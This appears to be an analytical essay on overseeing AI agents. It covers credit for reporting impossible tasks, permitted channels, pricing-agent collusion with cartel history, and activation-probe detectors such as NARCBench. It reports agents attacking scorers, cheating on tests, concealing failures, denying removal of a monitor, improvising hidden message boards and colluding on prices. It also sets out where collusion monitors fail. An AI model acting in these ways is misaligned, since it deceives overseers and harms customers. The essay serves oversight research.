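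Agents may also tamper with the measurement of outcomes. In METR's report, agents seeking a passing score spent much of their effort attacking the scorer. In Ghosh's study, passing a test did not prove that a program worked. The overseer therefore has to measure outcomes with tools that are as well protected as the log.

### Credit for reporting an impossible task

Scoring only successful outcomes can give an agent a reason to cheat. Gans and Holden analyse a case in which an agent gets credit only for completing a task that it cannot complete. The agent may then prefer an unauthorised attempt to stopping if the worst consequence is losing a reward it would not have received anyway. The developers of the test used at OpenAI estimate that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way, so many agents were in roughly this position.

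Suppose completing a task earns 10 and half of all attempts to cheat succeed. With no other penalty, cheating earns 5 on average, so the credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible must be more than 5 to make honesty the better choice. But this credit also gives agents a reason to give up on hard tasks. An agent with a 40% chance of solving a task honestly expects only 4 from trying, so it would do better to claim that the task is impossible. The organisation therefore has to check these claims, or at least a random sample of them, before it gives the credit.

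Even permission to report failure may help. In a pilot with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, Ghosh told the agent not to edit the tests and to say so if they could not all pass. The agent reported failure in all 12 runs. Without the second instruction, it declared the task done in four of 12 runs, although it disclosed the problem each time. Half of the later runs also put the agent under more pressure, so the two sets are not strictly comparable.

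Asking agents for a report takes even less effort. Ghosh asked for a final account after each of the 55 cheats in his main study, and the models named the special case every time. Without a request, Sonnet and the larger model Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of their 52 cases. However, those reports had no consequences for the models, and an agent that loses its reward whenever it confesses has a reason to stop. Agents also don't always answer direct questions truthfully, as when OpenAI's agent denied removing a monitor.

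### Permitted channels

Some unlogged actions meet a need that the approved interface does not. In the first message on the board that METR studied, an agent requested help with an impossible task. DeepMind's researchers recommended an open channel after their swarm cheated. A similar channel, with someone able to confirm that the task was broken, might have made the agent's search for help unnecessary.

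A ban on communication among agents may be hard to enforce. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May 2026, and Clark reports the discovery of another board used by the company's agents. He worries that such communication could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals. A permitted channel would let overseers see the conversation, though it would not remove that risk.

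A permitted channel has to be useful enough that agents prefer it. If it is slow, or if every awkward question leads to a penalty, agents have more reason to use a hidden route, and their behavior again depends on what they can do unseen. Agents that want to cheat together will have little use for a channel that an overseer reads, though they could also send coded messages through it. The permitted channel can still help the overseer interpret hidden messages. When honest agents have no other way to ask for help, many of the messages found outside the approved interface will be harmless. Once they have a good alternative, such a message is stronger evidence of a breach, and the overseer can respond with less risk of punishing an honest agent.

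## When visibility helps agents collude

Suppose two firms sell similar data, and each has an AI agent set its prices. Every round, an agent either charges a high price or secretly gives discounts, and the payoffs are the same as for keeping to the quota or exceeding it. Cooperation between the sellers is collusion here, because their customers pay the higher prices.

George Stigler explained in 1964 that such arrangements often fail because each member of a cartel gains by selling below the agreed price. The cartel lasts only if the others can detect secret cuts and respond. As with unlogged breaches of the quota, even without false alarms, two sellers with δ = 0.7 can hold their price under grim trigger only if each would notice at least 43% of the other's discounts. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, write that economists have widely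 come to accept secret discounts as a natural part of competition among a few sellers. An overseer who wants sellers to compete therefore has reason to hide each seller's discounts from the others, even if the same overseer publishes usage figures to protect a quota.

### A price list that raised prices

In October 1993, Denmark's antitrust authority, the Competition Council, decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete. Sellers posted list prices but gave large confidential discounts, and the Council hoped that buyers would use the figures to shop around. It collected invoice prices from 18 production sites in three regions. Roughly once a quarter, it published each site's list price, average price and average of its five lowest prices, usually three months late.

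The first figures came out in April 1994. Between January and October that year, the average price of the two grades rose by 19%, while consumer prices rose by about 2%. Around Aarhus, where the firms in the sample had almost the whole market, prices rose by 20–25% between April and July. Firms' prices there had differed from the local average by up to 30%. By the end they were within about 2–4% of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

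Albaek and colleagues looked for other causes of the price rise. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. Plants had plenty of capacity, since they had used only about 41% of it in 1987, when they produced over 50% more than in 1994. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper. Concrete prices also rose less in Copenhagen, where the sample covered only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants in the sample were too far apart to compete much. Both differences fit Stigler's argument. However, the evidence has a serious gap, because Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the Council published nothing.

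The Council stopped publishing in December 1996. By its own account, actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by going up.

The sellers would have had trouble producing such a record themselves. A firm that secretly gives discounts has reason to lie about them to its trade association, so its reports aren't credible without costly checks. The Council's figures were credible because they came from invoices. A marketplace that logs every sale through a fixed interface and shows the log to all sellers would give pricing agents an equally credible record much faster.

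### What pricing agents can see

Research on pricing software began with agents much simpler than language models. In simulations that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, each firm used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much profit each action tends to bring in each situation. The programs could see one another's most recent prices, and they learned to set prices above the competitive level. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) notes that nobody had programmed them to collude and that they could not communicate.

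In 2021, Calvano and colleagues let the programs see only the market price, like the firms in Green and Porter's model. Given enough time to learn, the programs still colluded. A low price set off a price war that was harsh at first and then faded, whether a rival or weak demand had caused the low price. Hiding individual actions thus did not prevent collusion, but it cost the programs profits in price wars that no rival had provoked, as in the theory.

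In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for two competing firms. Each model saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their prompts affected how high the prices went. The main comparison varied the wording but not what the models could see, so it doesn't show whether hiding rivals' prices would have made the market more competitive.

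Later work suggests that agents can collude with little information about one another. *Institutional AI* (Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with a lasting memory divided several product markets among themselves without exchanging messages. Telling agents not to collude did not reliably stop them. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and when they ran on different algorithms.

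### When a cartel hides its own records

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members could see, which suggests that more visibility doesn't always help colluders. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes how members of a graphite cartel passed around a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales, so that they all learned the total but not one another's figures. Cartels in plasterboard, copper tubes and polyethylene reported to an intermediary that returned only totals. These cartels were plainly illegal, so they can't have been withholding detail just to comply with the law.

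More information makes cheating in a cartel easier to detect and helps the members set the right price for current conditions, but it also lets each member see when cheating would be most profitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this last effect can outweigh the other two when members divide a market and each stays out of the others' territory. A firm notices at once if a rival enters its territory, so it doesn't need the rival's sales figures to detect a breach. It doesn't need them to set its own price either, so their main effect is to show when the rival's territory is worth invading.

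Suppose each of two agents has a home market, and invading the other's gains 3.5 when demand there is strong and 0.5 when it is weak. Strong and weak demand are equally likely, and an invader loses 2 in every later round. If agents don't know the current demand in each other's markets, an invasion gains 2 on average, and a δ of 0.5 is enough to deter it. If published sales figures let them predict demand one round ahead, they can wait for a strong round and gain 3.5. The threshold then rises to 3.5/5.5, or about 0.64, so publishing the figures would break up a cartel at δ = 0.6.

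*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) studies a bidding ring that used secrecy in a similar way. When the ring feared defection, it hid the planned winning bid from the members who were supposed to lose. A member who wanted to undercut that bid had to guess, and might lose the auction anyway.

Software could manage this kind of secrecy precisely. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) analyses a pricing algorithm that several competitors use and that has more information about demand or costs than they do. To maximise their joint profit, the algorithm tells them the exact conditions up to a cutoff, and beyond that tells them only that conditions are above it. When the hidden condition is demand, the firms can't tell when undercutting would be most profitable. They charge one price over the whole upper range, and in some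 conditions this price is higher than a monopolist would choose.

An overseer therefore can't treat a lack of shared data as proof of competition. According to MIT News, Wolitzky notes that firms under investigation defend themselves by pointing out how little information they shared. But the result on market division does not mean that publication is a general remedy. Danish concrete sellers served the same customers and had to detect each other's hidden discounts, and publication seems to have helped them collude.

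### Choosing who can read the record

An overseer can keep a complete log of the agents' actions and still choose which parts the agents can see. But any restriction that hides information from a cartel also hides it from agents with a useful agreement.

| What agents can see | Effect on collusion | Cost to a useful quota |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; only the overseer reads the log | Sellers must find another way to detect discounts | Agents can't punish breaches, so the overseer has to |
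| The full log, after a delay | Sellers respond later, which deters only patient ones | Agents also respond later to breaches of the quota |
| Totals | Sellers can't tell who gave discounts, unless there are only two | Agents can punish only as a group |
| Actions under changing names | Sellers can't single out a discounter | Agents can't build a reputation |

The first option has the smallest drawbacks if the overseer is willing to act. The overseer can fine agents that breach the quota, but sellers who want to fix prices can hardly ask it to punish discounts. However, the agents must trust it to read the log correctly, and it will sometimes penalize honest agents by mistake. Sellers may also rebuild the missing record. In the lysine cartel, a Swiss consulting firm audited the members' sales figures, as Awaya and Krishna (2020) mention in *Information exchange in cartels*. AI agents could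 rebuild the record by exchanging their own logs, so the overseer has to watch for that.

A short delay in revealing prices does little to prevent collusion. In the pricing example, the punishment deters discounts as long as δ, compounded over the time until rivals respond, stays above 1/2. A firm that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's would still be deterred even if rivals took six years to respond. The Danish delay of a few months was far too short to remove that deterrent.

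Delaying publication works better when agents are less patient, and it can sometimes break up a cartel while sparing a quota. Let δ be 0.9 per round, and suppose an agent gains 1 each round by breaking the quota or 2 each round by secretly discounting, and loses 2 per round of punishment in both cases. The quota then survives a delay of up to nine rounds, but the cartel survives a delay of only up to five, so publishing six to nine rounds late would break up the cartel and leave the quota intact. If breaking the quota were more tempting than discounting, delay would destroy the quota first. Delaying noisy figures can even help a cartel, because releasing entries in batches makes false alarms less damaging.

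Antitrust authorities generally allow firms to exchange totals. But Awaya and Krishna report that Japan's authority refused to allow this in an industry with two firms, because each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

Authorities have also restricted other kinds of information. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop publishing price increases they were not committed to. Antitrust practitioners often recommend sealed bids, which let a cartel member undercut the others before they can react. Concrete Products (2013) reported that Britain's Competition Commission was considering limits on the cement-market data the government itself released.

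A platform can often avoid the dilemma by separating the log by subject, as well as limiting who can read each part. Customers of a data service need to see one another's request counts to enforce a quota, but not the prices their rivals charge for products made from the data. The separation is imperfect if request counts reveal how much each firm is selling.

### Collusion that looks innocent in a log

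An overseer who can see every price still has to determine whether the agents agreed on them. Regulators use screens, which are statistical tests for patterns that competition rarely produces. Idowu and colleagues list several such patterns, including unusually similar prices, competitors withholding capacity at the same time, and bidders taking turns winning. A screen can justify an audit, but two agents may charge the same price without having agreed to, because they run on the same model and read the same cost data.

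An experiment can help distinguish these explanations. Idowu and colleagues suggest that auditors replay past interactions under changed conditions, or disturb the agents' communication and see whether coordination persists. For example, an auditor could make one pricing agent give a discount in a replay and watch its rival. If the rival cuts its price sharply for several rounds, accepts losses and then returns to the old price, it is probably enforcing an agreement. An agent that was only responding to the same cost data would have no reason to do this.

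Some collusion leaves no pattern in what agents write, so the overseer may need to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to recognise a colluding agent. They then combined the probes' scores for all the agents in a group.

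Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts. The first trains the probes on 50 scenarios in which four agents discuss a decision and vote. In half the runs, two of the agents have a private channel for planning and instructions to push through a particular option. The second part tests the probes on six new kinds of task, including code review and news writing, in 72 runs. The third is a card game in which two agents coordinate through remarks that look like ordinary conversation.

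Rose and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All four models reached 1.00 on the committee scenarios. For the other two parts, the table gives the result from the best of five ways of combining the agents' scores.

| Model | New kinds of task | Card game |
|---|---|---|
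| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.99 |

These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the best way of combining scores differed between models and tasks, and an overseer would have to choose one in advance. For GPT-OSS-20B on the card game, the worst of the five ways of combining scores reached only 0.40. This model also produced no usable collusion in three of the six new kinds of task. When Rose and colleagues doubled the group to eight agents but kept two colluders, the best score for Qwen3-32B on new tasks fell to 0.64.

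A monitor with a high AUROC can also have little practical use. When false alarms were limited to 1% of honest runs, the best method caught only 38% of the collusive runs on new tasks. If one group in a thousand colludes, then among 100,000 groups the monitor would correctly flag 38 and wrongly flag 999, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. An overseer could use it to choose which groups to audit, but should not punish groups on the basis of its alarms.

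The probes did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues tried them on a task in which two agents approve or reject each other's work. A software fault keeps the agents from sending enough of their work for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent's behavior counted as collusive, but the agents mentioned any coordination in only two of those rounds. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. Rose and colleagues caution that some of these agents may simply have judged badly.

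### An instruction is not a decision

In NARCBench, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions but refused. The NARCBench probe did not distinguish the refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples separated them perfectly, but removing the instructions from the model's input lowered its score to 0.61.

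They also tested their own version of another published detector, which flags agents whose internal state differs from that of normal agents. It flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers, so q − p is only 0.03 and an agent told to collude has almost no reason to refuse. To deter a gain of 2, an overseer relying on this detector would need a penalty of about 67, and an agent that refused would lose about 57 on average.

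Timing can also inflate detection scores. After a committee has voted, a trivial rule that flags votes for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.99, but it detects nothing before the vote, when an overseer could still prevent harm. Reading the public discussion helps little, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued openly for the option. The best detector Mohsin and Rahman could build from public positions caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

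The activations seem to contain some trace of the decision itself. When agents with identical prompts could choose freely whether to join, a probe trained on their choices distinguished those that joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instructions were gone. It caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, so no prompt mentioned it, and probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995. That result is encouraging, but the probes might have picked up some other trace of the training.

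Only someone with access to a model's activations can use such probes. A firm can use them on agents it runs on open models, and a developer can use them on its own models, but a data service can't access the activations of its customers' agents. It has to rely on the agents' actions or on information they provide.

### Rewarding the agent that breaks ranks

Antitrust authorities get much of their information from cartel members. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess avoids punishment, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. In the European truck cartel, MAN revealed the arrangement and escaped a fine of around €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other manufacturers a total of €2.93 billion.

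Idowu and colleagues describe a version for pricing agents that Banerjee proposed in 2023. A platform promises to top up the revenue of the first agent that cuts its price, but only if the others retaliate. In the pricing example, a lone discounter earns 5 once and then 1 per round. If the platform raises that 1 to 3 for as long as the retaliation lasts, cutting the price is better than colluding at any δ. Both agents can work this out, so neither can count on the other to keep prices high. In theory, they compete from the start and the platform never has to pay.

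Promising a reward to agents that report collusion is harder to do safely in practice. Agents could stage collusion and take turns collecting the reward, or file false reports against competitors. An agent that learned to keep prices high by trial and error may have no internal representation of an agreement that it could report. A platform that restricts communication among agents to prevent collusion must still let them contact the overseer. If agents can easily create new identities, sanctions against the remaining colluders are also weaker, as are other penalties.

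Leniency also weakens any arrangement the platform applies it to, including useful ones. If a platform mistook a useful quota for a cartel and rewarded the first agent to exceed it, the quota would collapse for the same reason a cartel would. Idowu and colleagues call telling the two apart the boundary problem, and warn that overly aggressive sanctions could make agents avoid legitimate cooperation.

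Agents' actions alone may not show whether they are colluding. Two agents that each send only 100 requests a day could be sparing a shared server or restricting the supply of a product they make from the data they request, and the request log would be the same in both cases. Rose and colleagues therefore define collusion partly by whether the platform's operator judges that it harms others, not by what the agents intend or gain. They point out that the attack on Hugging Face left no agent worse off but harmed an outside company.

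Measuring that harm requires a baseline, and for many new uses of AI agents nobody yet knows what prices or waiting times would be without an agreement. An overseer can start by recording how outsiders fare before and after the agents begin to coordinate. In Aarhus, the convergence of concrete prices suggested collusion because prices converged upwards while costs stayed flat. Convergence alone would have been ambiguous, since competition also pushes the prices of identical goods together.
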